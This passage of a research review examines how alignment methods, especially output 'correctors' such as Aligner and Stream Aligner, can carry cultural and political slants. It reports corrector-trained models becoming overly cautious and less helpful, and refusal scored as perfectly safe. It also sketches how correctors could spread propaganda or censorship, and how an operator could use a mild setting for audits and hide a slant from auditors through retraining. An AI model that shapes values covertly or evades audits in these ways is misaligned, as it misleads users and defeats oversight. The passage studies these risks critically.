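*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) provided early evidence that alignment favours some countries. The study compared open models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families before and after alignment. In one test, the models were given transcripts of a guessing game and had to name the secret word. The base models did about equally well with American, Indian and Nigerian English. Supervised fine-tuning of one Mistral model then improved its accuracy for all three groups but opened a gap between them, with gains of 29.3 percentage points for American speakers, 20.3 for Nigerian speakers and 15.2 for Indian speakers.

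Alignment also moved the models' opinions closer to those of the US public relative to opinion in China, Jordan and Nigeria, but not relative to opinion in Germany or Australia. One public reward model, Starling, ranked countries much as Americans did in a Gallup poll, but the language model trained with it stayed close to its base model instead of adopting this ranking. Ryan and colleagues infer that a reward model has little influence on subjects absent from the training prompts.

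Newer datasets cover more of the world, though unevenly. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) finds that models consistently match public opinion poorly in countries such as Bangladesh, Egypt and Iraq. None of these is among the seven countries for which *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) found many preference pairs in PRISM. Zhang and colleagues released a dataset of 233,319 comparisons, two-thirds of them in languages other than English, by 3,603 raters in their five countries. *PALMs* (2026) trains one model per country on this data, but another language model first translates everything into English, which could remove some cultural detail.

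Agarwal and colleagues avoided the cost of recruiting raters by using an existing survey of values in 92 countries. They took 100 respondents from each of 20 countries and had language models turn each person's survey answers into everyday dilemmas. Each dilemma came with one response that fitted the person's values and one that did not, which gave about 500,000 preference pairs.

The researchers then trained separate versions of a small Llama model for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, and tested them on 900 dilemmas based on a different cultural framework. The average distance between a model's scores and its country's scores fell by 15.7% for Japan and 27.7% for India, with the other three in between. Telling the original model where the user came from reduced the distance by at most 6.3%. In blind comparisons with the original model, evaluators picked the trained model's answer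 as more typical of their country 72% of the time in India and 71% in Japan. In Brazil they picked it 58% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance.

The five trained models still resembled one another far more than the five countries do. They preserved only about 18% of the variation between the countries' profiles, while supervised fine-tuning on the same data preserved 30%. Training on a country's data can therefore move a model toward that country's profile but still miss most of the differences between countries.

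### Written principles and their authors

Constitutional AI replaces many human comparisons with written principles. A model compares two answers and picks the one that better fits a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", which produces a preference pair. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate such principles more easily than crowdworkers' opaque choices. However, a company still usually writes the principles.

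Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, tested what happens when the public supplies the principles. A representative sample of 1,002 US adults proposed 1,127 statements about how an AI should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. An analysis of the votes divided participants into two opinion groups, and the researchers scored each statement as follows:

consensus score = share of group 1 that agrees × share of group 2 that agrees

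A statement supported by 75% of each group scores 0.56, while one supported by 90% of one group and 50% of the other scores 0.45. The cut-off was about 0.72, so a statement equally popular in both groups needed roughly 85% support.

About half the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitution. On BBQ, a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question lacks the information needed to answer it, the model trained with the public constitution was less biased on all nine social dimensions. The two models did equally well in language and mathematics, and people who used them found little difference in helpfulness.

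The public constitution had no measurable effect on whether the model leaned conservative or liberal. The public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group than the other model's, probably because it declined to give opinions more often. The selection rule may partly explain why the two models leaned similarly. It protects a group from principles that most of its members reject, but it also excludes any principle that only one group supports, and such principles are the most likely to give a model a political position.

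The researchers also influenced the outcome, as they acknowledge. They screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI and wrote 21 statements to start the discussion, a third of them inspired by Anthropic's principles. They removed statements they considered hateful, irrelevant or unclear, then merged and reworded the rest by hand. They left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

The model doing the rating also has to interpret the principles. If a principle calls for the most "unbiased" answer, the model applies whatever idea of bias it has already learned. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how well their models followed each principle, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated this. A company can therefore publish principles without knowing how closely its model follows them.

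### Truthfulness data with a political lean

Training a model to prefer true statements can give it a political slant, as Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They trained reward models of three sizes on four datasets of true and false statements, covering everyday facts, science, Wikipedia entries and common misconceptions. They had the reward models score 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements that GPT-3.5 had written on matching topics. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, left-leaning statements received higher scores on average. Larger models usually leaned further.

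The researchers found very little political material in the datasets and removed it before training, so it is unlikely to explain the pattern. They also checked whether true statements and left-leaning ones shared a writing style. A simple model that used only short word sequences reproduced the pattern for one dataset but not for the other three. The cause remains unknown, but the base models may have already learned to associate accuracy with one political side, much as Christian and colleagues found that reward models inherit other values.

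Whether this counts as bias depends on the topic. A left-leaning statement about the climate might score higher because it fits the scientific evidence better, and a reward model that treated both sides equally would then be less truthful. This defence is weaker for labour unions, where the models also leaned left, and for the death penalty and taxes, where they leaned right, because facts alone cannot settle those disputes. Fulay and colleagues tested only reward models, so they did not measure how much of the lean would reach a chatbot's answers.

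### The dispute over neutrality

If raters, principles and even factual data can carry a lean, a developer might aim for neutrality. Fisher and colleagues argue that complete neutrality is impossible but think it is still worth approximating. They borrow philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree. Partial neutrality respects people's right to make up their own minds, and it is prudent when nobody can be sure which view is best. The researchers propose eight approximations, each of which reduces usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness or the user's control.

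| Approximation | What it does | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | declines to answer | usefulness, user control |
| Avoidance | gives related information instead | clarity, user control |
| Reasonable pluralism | presents all reasonable views | safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | labels the bias in an answer | safety, fairness |
| Uniform neutrality | answers alike whoever is asking | user control |
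| Reflective neutrality | matches the user's own leaning | safety, fairness |
| System transparency | discloses the model's overall bias | safety, fairness |
| Neutrality through diversity | relies on many models with different leanings | safety, clarity |

Fisher and colleagues also tested nine models on 7,314 political queries. *Embracing Contradiction* reports that refusing to answer was perfectly safe but scored poorly on usefulness, while presenting several views was fair but risked overwhelming the reader.

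Neutrality also has drawbacks. Many users prefer a model that shares their views, and they may see an attempt at balance as censorship. Fisher and colleagues add that the quality of available information may differ between political viewpoints, so equal representation could require a model to include misinformation.

Representing more views can also conflict with safety. When Agarwal and colleagues trained models on national values, scores for gender equality barely changed on average. They suggest that existing safety training may have limited the change, since matching some countries' values more closely could mean endorsing unequal rights to work. Their dataset contains arguments that bribery is justifiable or that men have a greater right to jobs, whenever a survey respondent held that view. They do not settle whether a model that repeats such arguments represents a culture faithfully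 or reproduces a harmful bias.

Ali and colleagues conclude the opposite, that inclusive methods improve safety. Their evidence comes from toxicity ratings in two Western countries, and keeping the raters' disagreement in the data made the models less toxic. This evidence does not cover cases where a group sincerely wants an answer that safety rules forbid, so both conclusions could be right.

A model tuned to a country's average would also misrepresent many of its citizens. Zhang and colleagues found large differences in values within all five countries they surveyed, and a national average can hide a minority's values much as a majority label does. Neutrality through diversity would need no single target if users could choose between models with different leanings. The 21 models that Zhang and colleagues tested offered very little of that choice, at least in English.

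## How a corrector learns the values it imposes

With a corrector, developers build their choices about raters and principles into a separate model, which can then revise the answers of many others. Much of the work on correctors builds on the design Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Aligner*. They wanted an alternative to RLHF and DPO, which developers must repeat for every new model and cannot apply without access to its weights.

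### Learning to edit from examples

Each training example is a triple of a question, an original answer and a corrected answer. The corrector receives the first two and learns to produce the third. Training minimises the average of this loss over all the triples:

loss = −log μ(corrected answer | original answer, question)

Here μ is the probability the corrector gives to the corrected answer. The loss is 0.69 when μ is 50%, 0.05 when it is 95%, and zero when it is 100%.

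Ji and colleagues derive this loss from the behaviour of the two models together. The upstream model could write many different drafts, and the corrector could turn any of them into the same final answer. The chance of that final answer is therefore a sum over all possible drafts. The original answer in the dataset is one of these drafts, so the sum is at least as large as its contribution:

P(corrected answer | question) ≥ μ(corrected answer | original answer, question) × π(original answer | question)

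The symbol π stands for the upstream model's probabilities, which training does not change, so raising μ raises the guaranteed minimum for the whole system. In practice, the method is supervised fine-tuning with one line of code changed to add the original answer to the input, along with an instruction to edit it to make it "more helpful and harmless".

A corrector also has to learn when to leave an answer as it is. Ji and colleagues begin with a warm-up that trains the corrector only to copy, using examples in which the "corrected" answer is identical to the original. This makes copying the default, and training on real corrections then teaches the corrector which answers need to change. The team tried warm-ups that used between 2% and 50% of the training data and found that the step improved the finished corrector, though the best amount was hard to determine.

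The corrector works only with text, so it can revise the answers of models that companies offer through a paid interface. Ji and colleagues trained each corrector once and applied it to 11 upstream models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and three sizes of Llama 2. A slant in any one corrector could have reached the users of all 11 models. Competition between chatbots would offer little protection against such a slant if the same corrector revised several competitors' answers.

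### Where the corrections came from

Ji and colleagues collected about 27,000 questions from public sources, including the Alpaca instructions, conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, and Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. Several open models answered them, producing 57,000 question–answer pairs and eventually about 50,000 triples. GPT-4 wrote corrections for 43.19% of the pairs, human annotators for 27.10% and Llama2-70B-Chat for 6.69%. The remaining 23% may be answers the researchers kept because they already met the principles, or pairs they filtered out.

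Hardly anyone would oppose the principles of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, but somebody had to decide what they required in each case. The human annotators first wrote a harmless version of an answer and then a final version that was also helpful. GPT-4 and Llama2-70B-Chat were prompted to "neutralize the harmful content" with as few changes as possible and without adding information. The prompt did not define harm, but it referred to a set of restriction rules, which the paper does not print. Unless those rules did define it, the models had to apply whatever idea of harm they had learned from OpenAI's and Meta's alignment training.

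The prompt's only worked example does more than remove harm. A user asks how to embarrass someone who humiliated them, and the original answer advises against revenge but then suggests ways to take it. The sample correction deletes those suggestions and adds new advice, telling the user to "focus on your own confidence and self-worth".

The trained corrector could replace one reasonable opinion with another. In one of the paper's examples, a parent says their daughter watched YouTube after being told not to, and Alpaca-7B recommends taking away her tablet. The corrector instead recommends an open conversation and a way for her to earn back her privileges. Parents in many families and cultures would consider taking away the tablet a good answer.

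In a second, openly political example, a user dismisses Black Lives Matter as thugs and criminals. Llama2-70B-Chat refuses to answer, explaining that the movement seeks to address systemic racism and police brutality. The corrector drops the refusal and acknowledges that the user may have concerns. It also calls racism and police brutality "two serious issues that affect our society", a judgment the original answer did not state. Many readers would agree with it, but a corrector that only removed harm would have no reason to add it. These examples, which Ji and colleagues chose as illustrations, do not show how often the corrector changes an opinion.

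A corrector may also inherit values from its base model. Ji and colleagues built the smallest of their three correctors on Gemma and the other two on Llama 2. Christian and colleagues found that reward models inherited different leanings depending on whether they were built on later versions of Gemma or of Llama. Nobody seems to have tested whether correctors also inherit such leanings.

### Opposite corrections with the same loss

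The loss measures only how well the corrector predicts the corrections in its dataset, not whether they are true, fair or harmless. The words "helpful and harmless" in the instruction do not change this, because they are the same in every example. If the corrections were propaganda, the corrector would learn to produce propaganda when told to make an answer helpful and harmless.

For example, suppose the upstream model answers the immigration question, "A halt would ease the pressure on housing, but it would leave hospitals short of staff." Two teams correct this answer under opposite principles.

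- **Team A** puts the interests of current residents first. Its correction reads: "A halt would ease the pressure on housing that residents face, and hospitals could train local staff instead."
- **Team B** puts the interests of people who want to migrate first. Its correction reads: "A halt would shut out people who are looking for safety and work, and it would leave hospitals short of staff."

Suppose, for simplicity, that a corrector can produce only these two revisions and gives each a probability of 50% before training. Each team then trains a copy until it gives that team's revision a probability of 95%.

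| Corrector | Loss on team A's correction | Loss on team B's correction |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Trained by team A | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| Trained by team B | 3.00 | 0.05 |

Each corrector scores almost perfectly on its own loss and very poorly on the other's. Testing either corrector on new questions would not reveal its slant if the same team also wrote the test corrections. A toxicity filter would probably pass both revisions, since both are polite. A third team that valued balance might have seen no mistake in the original answer and kept it, in which case the ideal corrector would copy it.

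The loss is symmetric between the two teams, but training may be harder for one of them. If the base model already favoured team B's position, team A's corrector would start with a higher loss and might need more examples.

An existing dataset treats neutrality as a fault. In *Adversarial Alignment*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary chatbot partly on mistaken statements paired with rebuttals, judging statements by their agreement with mainstream Chinese values. One training example rebuts the statement that Pakistan is neutral on Taiwan. When they tested models, an answer that fully agreed with those values scored 5 points and a neutral one scored 3. A corrector trained on such pairs would treat a neutral answer about Taiwan as something to fix.

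Ji and colleagues warn that, in theory, "this dataset could train AI assistants for harmful or malicious purposes", and they condemn such use. Someone could misuse it by swapping the original and corrected answers, so that the same loss trained a corrector to make careful answers harmful. This would be the kind of reversal that West and Aydin describe. But someone who wanted a political slant would probably need new corrections, because the dataset mostly concerns safety and helpfulness.

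### New values from a new prompt

New corrections can take little work to write. In *Aligners*, Ngweta, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) had a language model, Falcon-40B, write all of their training data. They gave it 20 hand-written combinations of question type, topic and question, and it generated many more. A second prompt had it write a bad and a good answer to each question. This prompt contained a few principles and some worked examples, each with an original answer, a critique and a correction. For the "ethical" corrector, the principles were care, politeness and fairness, and in one of the five examples the original answer needed no change.

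The researchers produced over 100,000 examples for each of three correctors, which they called ethical, factuality and helpful. To train a corrector for a different purpose, a developer need only change the principles and the worked examples, since the rest of the process is automatic. This lets a small organisation address a problem that large developers have ignored. A censor could also use the process to train a corrector by writing a page of principles and examples.

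With so few worked examples, each one has a lot of influence. One of the five in the ethical prompt is about whether people on death row should be killed instantly. The original answer is yes. The corrected answer is no, because appeals take time and some condemned people have turned out to be innocent. In the prompt for the helpful corrector, one correction replaces a refusal to say whether all Christians are hypocrites with the answer that some are, "because they rarely practice what they preach". Other authors could have written different corrections under the same principles.

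Ngweta and colleagues use a separate classifier, which they call an inspector, to decide whether an answer needs correcting. It learns from the same data as the corrector, with bad answers labelled 0 and good ones labelled 1. The inspector scores each new answer between 0 and 1, and the corrector revises only those that score below 0.5. This prevents some needless edits, but the inspector is not an independent check on the corrector's values. If the data treated every defence of an immigration halt as a fault, the inspector would flag those answers and the corrector would rewrite them.

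The inspector matters because a corrector may rewrite answers that need no correction. Azmat, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs*, found that the ethical corrector, used on its own, also altered many safe answers. They trained a corrector that first classifies each answer as harmful or not, then rewrites only those classified as harmful.

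*An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (Campbell, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single corrector with six small add-ons to the upstream model, which cover social bias, profanity, sexual content, violence, unethical behaviour and other harm. A further add-on, the router, selects which of the six, if any, should revise an answer. Since there is no category for political slant, the router might pass a slanted answer as harmless.

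Campbell and colleagues took existing datasets with safe and unsafe answers to the same questions and used a safe answer as the "correction" of an unsafe one, rather than having corrections written for this system. In one dataset, they paired every safe answer with every unsafe answer to the same question, even if the two had nothing else in common. A corrector trained this way may learn to replace an answer instead of repairing it, and so discard its legitimate points along with the harmful ones.

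Operators can add or remove a corrector with only minor retraining of the router. Campbell and colleagues consider this flexibility essential because definitions of risk depend on a community's "cultural, regulatory, and geopolitical context". It could let a hospital add a corrector for careless medical advice, or a government add one for criticism of its leaders.

### Why a small model can shift a large one

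Some of these correctors are tiny compared with the models they correct. Ngweta and colleagues explain how this is possible by dividing an answer into content and style:

answer = content + θ₁ × style₁ + θ₂ × style₂ + …

Each θ is a number that describes how strongly the model tends towards a style, such as politeness. The content part is hard to learn because it requires knowledge of the world. The upstream model has already supplied the content, so the corrector only has to learn how to adjust the style. Ji and colleagues similarly argue that a corrector can concentrate on values because it does not have to answer the question from scratch.

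Ngweta and colleagues illustrated the idea with a simulation in which lists of numbers stood in for questions and answers. The content of each answer was a complicated function of 100 input numbers, and each style added the same fixed amounts to every answer. Five hundred examples were enough to learn the style but not the whole function. This is unsurprising, because the researchers had defined style as something simple. The simulation does not show that values in real answers are equally simple.

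A corrector needs little knowledge to delete the case for an immigration halt or make it sound less respectable. But to add a missing argument or replace a false statistic, it must have learned that argument or the correct figure. Of the three correctors that Ngweta and colleagues trained, the factuality corrector generally performed worst, and they suggest that correcting false claims may require more powerful models. Small correctors may therefore be better at softening or suppressing an answer than at adding what it lacks.

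The simulation also tested two correctors working on the same answer. In each round, the corrector with the lower inspector score revised the answer, and the process stopped when both scores exceeded 0.9 or after five rounds. When the two styles were independent, each corrector had to act once. When the styles supported each other, one revision raised both scores above 0.9. When they conflicted, improving one score lowered the other, and the process ended without both scores exceeding 0.9.

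Conflicts like this could easily occur in politics. A corrector that promotes national unity and one that represents minority views might keep undoing each other's changes. Ngweta and colleagues used each corrector at most once on real answers, so their process always ends. But a later corrector can still undo an earlier one's work without any further check, so their order may decide which values the user sees. The three correctors they tested mostly supported one another, so they saw this conflict only in the simulation.

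### Correcting one sentence at a time

A small corrector can also get the upstream model to supply the knowledge it lacks. Lou, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Stream Aligner*, have the upstream model write a single sentence, which the corrector copies or rewrites. The upstream model then continues from the corrected text, and the two models alternate until the answer is complete. The loss is the same as before, except that it applies to one sentence and also takes the earlier sentences into account:

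loss = −log μ(corrected sentence | original sentence, question, answer so far)

Suppose the upstream model begins its answer on immigration with "Economists disagree about whether a halt would raise wages", and the corrector changes this to "A halt would probably raise wages for the lowest paid". The upstream model, which is the larger of the two, will tend to write a second sentence that fits the first, perhaps with a reason why wages would rise. It then provides arguments for a position the corrector chose. Lou and colleagues intended this effect for mathematics, where correcting an early mistake helps the model get the rest of a solution right. They did not test it on political questions.

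Lou and colleagues took all their corrections from three models: GPT-4, Llama3-70B-Instruct and Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, from the Chinese company Alibaba. They told the models to "Rewrite the bad, improve the neutral, and keep the good". This rule allows more intervention than the prompt for Aligner, which asked for no changes to harmless answers, because a sentence with nothing wrong in it may still need improvement. Lou and colleagues repeat the earlier warning that someone could misuse the dataset.

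Correcting each sentence also makes the corrector's influence harder to measure. With an ordinary corrector, an auditor who has both versions can compare the finished answer with the original. When the two models alternate, there is never a complete original, so the auditor would have to run the upstream model separately. Even then, some differences could be due to chance.

### Adjusting the strength and direction of a correction

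An operator can make a finished corrector more or less interventionist without retraining it. Ji and colleagues recorded the internal signals of a corrector built on Llama2-7B as it processed copied and corrected answers, then extracted the main difference between the two sets of signals. Adding a multiple of this difference to the corrector's signals made it edit more, and subtracting it made it edit less. They measured the effect with an edit ratio:

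edit ratio = number of word fragments inserted, deleted or replaced ÷ length of the original answer

The average ratio rose almost linearly with the size of the adjustment (R² ≈ 0.93), from near-copying to much heavier editing than usual. Lou and colleagues found the same approximately linear pattern in their sentence-level corrector. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) achieves similar control with a different method, an add-on that starts out as a pure copying operation. After training, the operator can blend the add-on's predictions with the original model's in any proportion.

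These adjustments change how much a corrector edits, while its training data determine the direction of the edits. If a corrector's edits on immigration usually favour one side, a stronger setting would probably make the answers more slanted, though neither Ji nor Lou and colleagues tested this. Testing the corrector at one setting would provide little evidence about its effect at another. The operator could choose a mild setting for an audit and a stronger one before an election.

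Other correctors let the operator choose the direction as well. *VISA* describes values with ten numbers between −1 and +1, one for each of the basic human values in a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as tradition and benevolence. One model estimates the values in the original answer, and another translates an instruction such as "Make this response more conservation-oriented" into a change in the ten numbers. The rewriter then aims for the resulting target. During training, it receives this reward:

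reward = (similarity between the rewrite's values and the target + 1) + agreement with the original's facts

The similarity ranges from −1 for opposite values to +1 for a perfect match, so a rewrite that perfectly matches a target in favour of tradition gets the same score as one that does so for the opposite target. Unlike Aligner's loss, the reward includes a term for facts, which discourages the rewriter from inventing or deleting claims. This term does not prevent a slant through tone or emphasis, because the method is meant to change how the text expresses values.

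The training data strongly influence the rewriter. Its 45,442 training examples drew on the multi-country preference dataset that Zhang and colleagues released, but a language model assigned the value scores. The model that estimates values learned from GPT-4o, so a user who asks for more tradition gets GPT-4o's version of tradition, which may not match their own.

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly revises an answer to bring it closer to a target set of values. A planner lists the changes, and a rewriter carries them out. The changes must affect the recommendation, not just the wording, and must not name the values, so the user receives different advice without being told which values produced it.

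### Teaching the upstream model to agree with its corrector

A corrector normally leaves the upstream model unchanged, so removing the corrector also removes its influence. But if the developer trains the upstream model on the corrected answers, that influence remains. Ji and colleagues propose using the corrected answers either as examples for supervised fine-tuning or as the chosen answers in preference pairs for RLHF or DPO, with the original answers as the rejected ones.

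They tested both on models of different sizes, using answers written by the small Alpaca-7B and revised by a corrector. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that the retrained model won minus the percentage it lost, averaged over two sets of test questions.

| Upstream model | Corrector | Training method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 7B | fine-tuning | +14.0 | +63.7 |
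| Alpaca-7B | 7B | RLHF | −38.9 | +62.6 |
| Alpaca-7B | 7B | DPO | −51.3 | +57.1 |
| Alpaca2-13B | 7B | fine-tuning | +28.4 | +59.6 |
| Alpaca2-13B | 7B | RLHF | +21.6 | +43.9 |
| Alpaca2-13B | 7B | DPO | −9.6 | +68.4 |
| Alpaca2-70B | 13B | fine-tuning | +8.2 | +61.6 |

The corrector's standard of harmlessness carried over in every case, even to a model more than five times the corrector's size. Helpfulness fell in three of the four cases that used preference training, which Ji and colleagues attribute to cautious answers that gave less information. The upstream model may therefore learn an exaggerated version of the corrector's caution.

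Preference pairs from a corrector could also transmit a political slant very efficiently. If the corrector had a slant, the two texts in each pair would differ only in what it had changed, and the version favoring its side would always be marked as preferred. Bhatia and colleagues used artificial pairs with this structure to shift models' positions.

Developers can repeat the process by correcting the retrained model's answers and training it on the corrected versions. Ji and colleagues did this for three rounds with a 7B model and report that both safety and helpfulness improved each time. If the corrector copies answers that already meet its standard, it should change less each round, and the upstream model should gradually settle on the corrector's values. A corrector that also rewrites acceptable answers might keep pushing the model further.

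*When Personas Become Harmful* (2026) uses the same approach to teach "global citizenship values", which are meant to encourage cultural awareness without promoting particular values too strongly. It starts with combinations of topics and personas that provoke harmful answers. A language model revises these answers according to a list of the values. The upstream model then learns to imitate the revised answers and, through DPO, to prefer them to its originals. It thus also learns the reviser's judgment of what counts as promoting a value too strongly.

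After this kind of training, the developer can remove the corrector and keep its effects. An auditor examining the finished product would find a single model and no separate editing step. To trace a slant back to the corrector, the auditor would need the training data or a copy of the upstream model from before retraining.

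## Whether correctors reduce bias

In published tests, the people and models that compared answers judged the corrected ones less harmful. There is much less evidence about bias. Ji et al. and Ngweta et al. both tested their correctors on questions about politics and discrimination, but neither measured how often answers were biased before and after correction.

### What the Aligner scores measure

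Ji and colleagues compared each upstream model's original answers with the corrected versions and summarised the comparisons in one number:

score = (wins − losses) ÷ (wins + losses + ties)

A score of 24% could come from 40 wins, 16 losses and 44 ties, or from 62 wins and 38 losses. It does not mean that harm fell by 24%.

Aligner-7B, the middle of three sizes, averaged 23.8% for harmlessness across 11 upstream models. This is the mean of its scores on two sets of provocative questions, BeaverTails (21.2%) and HarmfulQA (26.4%). The paper gives two averages for helpfulness, 68.9% and 21.9%, which cover different tests.

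| Test | Quality compared | Average score of Aligner-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Empathetic Dialogue | empathy | 82.5% |
| DialogSum | reasoning about dialogues | 55.2% |
| BeaverTails | helpfulness | 27.6% |
| HarmfulQA | helpfulness | 16.1% |

The gain averages 68.9% in the first two rows, which mainly reflects warmer replies to emotional messages and better handling of dialogues. It averages 21.9% in the last two rows, which cover risky questions, where bias is more likely to matter.

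The gains also depended heavily on the upstream model. On HarmfulQA, Aligner-7B scored 70.7% for harmlessness with Alpaca-7B, which had no safety alignment, but only 4.1% with Llama2-70B-Chat, which Meta had already aligned. It also made Llama2-70B-Chat's answers to those questions less helpful, with a score of −6.6%.

The paper's appendices add tests of coding, mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following, but no direct test of political, cultural or stereotype bias. BeaverTails includes questions about politics and discrimination among its 14 categories of harm, but Ji and colleagues report one score for all of them. A corrector could improve answers about weapons and drugs, make those about politics worse, and still get a good score.

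### Results on politics and discrimination

Ngweta and colleagues came closer to testing bias by selecting four BeaverTails categories: controversial topics and politics; discrimination, stereotypes and injustice; hate speech and offensive language; and misinformation about ethics, laws and safety. They combined their three correctors and used the inspectors to choose which ones to apply. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the corrected answers in the four categories combined. These answers came from the strongest version of the correctors, built on Microsoft's small Phi-2 model.

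| Upstream model | Against its original answers | Against the developer's aligned version | Against the same answers corrected by a 7B Aligner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-40B | 79.9% | 68.7% | 38.5% |
| Llama-2-13B | 81.1% | 66.3% | 35.4% |
| Llama-2-70B | 79.7% | 71.5% | 39.1% |

The paper reports separate results for politics and discrimination only for Llama-2-13B, in a bar chart with no printed values. In both categories, the corrected answers won more than half the comparisons with the original answers and with Meta's aligned version. More precise figures would not add much, because the 700 questions average only 50 per category. With 50 questions, a corrector whose true win rate was 60% could easily score from 46% to 74%.

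The correctors' instructions also covered some kinds of bias better than others. The fairness principle includes gender, race and sexual orientation, but not political views. The prompt for the factuality corrector includes a question about which of two men is a terrorist, the one from Afghanistan or the one from England, and the correction is that there is not enough information to tell. BBQ, the stereotype test that Huang and colleagues used, contains similar questions. These questions have a correct answer, so Ngweta and colleagues could have measured a stereotype rate without a judge, but they reported only win rates.

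The results depended heavily on the test questions. On questions the team had generated, its correctors beat the 7B Aligner in 60–65% of comparisons, compared with 35–39% on BeaverTails. Ji is the lead author of BeaverTails, and some of Aligner's training questions came from a dataset related to it. Each corrector therefore did better on questions that resembled its own training data, which makes it hard to predict how either would do on an unfamiliar political topic.

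Azmat and colleagues compared the two designs on three other base models. A panel of three language models preferred the 7B Aligner's version to the original in 95.0% of BeaverTails comparisons, and the ethical corrector's version in 63.3%. In the same kind of comparison, a panel of three reward models preferred the Aligner's version 92.9% of the time and the ethical corrector's 48.4%. The ethical corrector might have done better with its inspector, which the researchers did not use.

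They also measured how far the models complied with harmful requests, on a scale from 0 (safe) to 1 (most harmful). For requests involving hate and harassment, the average across the three base models fell from 0.26 to 0.07 with Aligner and to 0.04 with the ethical corrector. This is good evidence that correctors can remove openly hateful content, but little evidence about stereotypes in ordinary answers, because a corrector can score well on these requests by refusing them.

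### Why a model judge's preference is weak evidence

A judge may prefer the corrected answer for reasons unrelated to bias. If the upstream model's answer about immigration is balanced but rude, and the corrector makes it polite but one-sided, a judge looking for harm will probably prefer the correction. The correction then counts as a win even though it is more biased than the original.

The instructions for the judge can widen this gap. Ji and colleagues gave GPT-4 a list of factors to consider, which included aggression, discrimination and misinformation but not political slant. They asked for one overall verdict on which answer was more harmful and told GPT-4 to avoid ties where possible, so a slight difference in tone could decide a comparison.

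Longer answers may also explain some of the helpfulness gains. Claude 2 had the largest helpfulness gains on both safety datasets, and its answers more than tripled in average length after correction. Length cannot explain every gain, since Aligner shortened the answers of the Llama2 chat models and still made most of them more helpful on BeaverTails.

The evidence is weaker still when the model judging the results is related to the one that wrote the corrections. GPT-4 wrote more of Aligner's corrections than any other source and then judged the results. It also did both for Lou and colleagues' sentence-by-sentence corrector. If GPT-4 misclassified a slanted phrase as neutral, it could put the phrase into the training data. The corrector would then learn to use the phrase, and GPT-4 could give it a higher score for doing so.

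Human checks reduce this concern about harm, but not about slant. In a blind evaluation of the smallest Aligner paired with Alpaca-7B, human raters gave it a harmlessness score of 62.2%, close to the 65.3% GPT-4 gave it. These raters were also comparing harm, and they belonged to a single annotation team, apparently in Beijing. People in other countries might disagree with them about which political answers are harmful.

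There is a little evidence that GPT-4 favoured Aligner, the corrector it had helped to train. On BeaverTails, GPT-4 preferred the correctors from Ngweta and colleagues to Aligner in 35–39% of comparisons, while PairRM, an open model trained to rank answers, preferred them in 37–44%. However, this difference largely disappeared on the team's own questions.

Judges also disagree with one another. Azmat and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement) and found 0.28 among the panel of language models and 0.43 among the reward models. Alpha can be misleadingly low when nearly all verdicts favour the same side, as they did for Aligner. But it was still only about 0.4 on BeaverTails for the ethical corrector, whose wins and losses were more evenly split.

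### A simple model of fixing and adding bias

A corrector can remove bias from some answers and add it to others, and a win rate does not separate the two effects. A simple model does. Let b be the share of the upstream model's answers that are biased, c the share of those that the corrector fixes, and i the share of the unbiased answers to which it adds bias:

bias rate after correction = b × (1 − c) + (1 − b) × i

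The table uses invented values for a hypothetical corrector that fixes 70% of biased answers (c = 0.7) and adds bias to 5% of unbiased ones (i = 0.05).

| Bias rate before | After one correction | After two | After many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 15% | 8.75% | 6.7% |
| 10% | 7.5% | 6.9% | 6.7% |
| 5% | 6.25% | 6.6% | 6.7% |
| 0% | 5% | 6.25% | 6.7% |

The same corrector helps a model that starts at 10% and harms one that starts at 5%. Repeated correction brings every model to the same rate:

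corrector's own level = i ÷ (c + i)

Here that is 0.05 ÷ 0.75, or about 6.7%. Correction reduces bias only if the upstream model starts above this level.

As upstream models improve, a corrector must add bias less often to be useful. If only 1% of a model's answers are biased, a corrector that fixes 70% of them (c = 0.7) must add bias to fewer than about 0.7% of the unbiased answers to reduce bias overall. The small gains that Ji and colleagues found with Llama2-70B-Chat would fit this pattern, although good original answers also leave any corrector less to improve.

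The total can also hide a change in the kind of bias. When the rate falls from 10% to 7.5%, 3 percentage points of the remaining bias come from the upstream model and 4.5 from the corrector. If the original bias favoured the right and the new bias favours the left, a test that averages the two would show an almost neutral model, even though 7.5% of its answers would be slanted.

A widely used corrector would also make different models more alike. In the example, one correction narrows the gap between a model at 40% and a model at 5% from 35 percentage points to 8.75.

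In real correctors, c and i will vary. A corrector that misses a subtle bias the first time will probably miss it again, so repeated correction might stop helping before bias reaches the predicted level. A corrector may also add bias mainly on certain topics, in which case an average over all topics would understate the problem on those topics.

### How often correctors rewrite harmless answers

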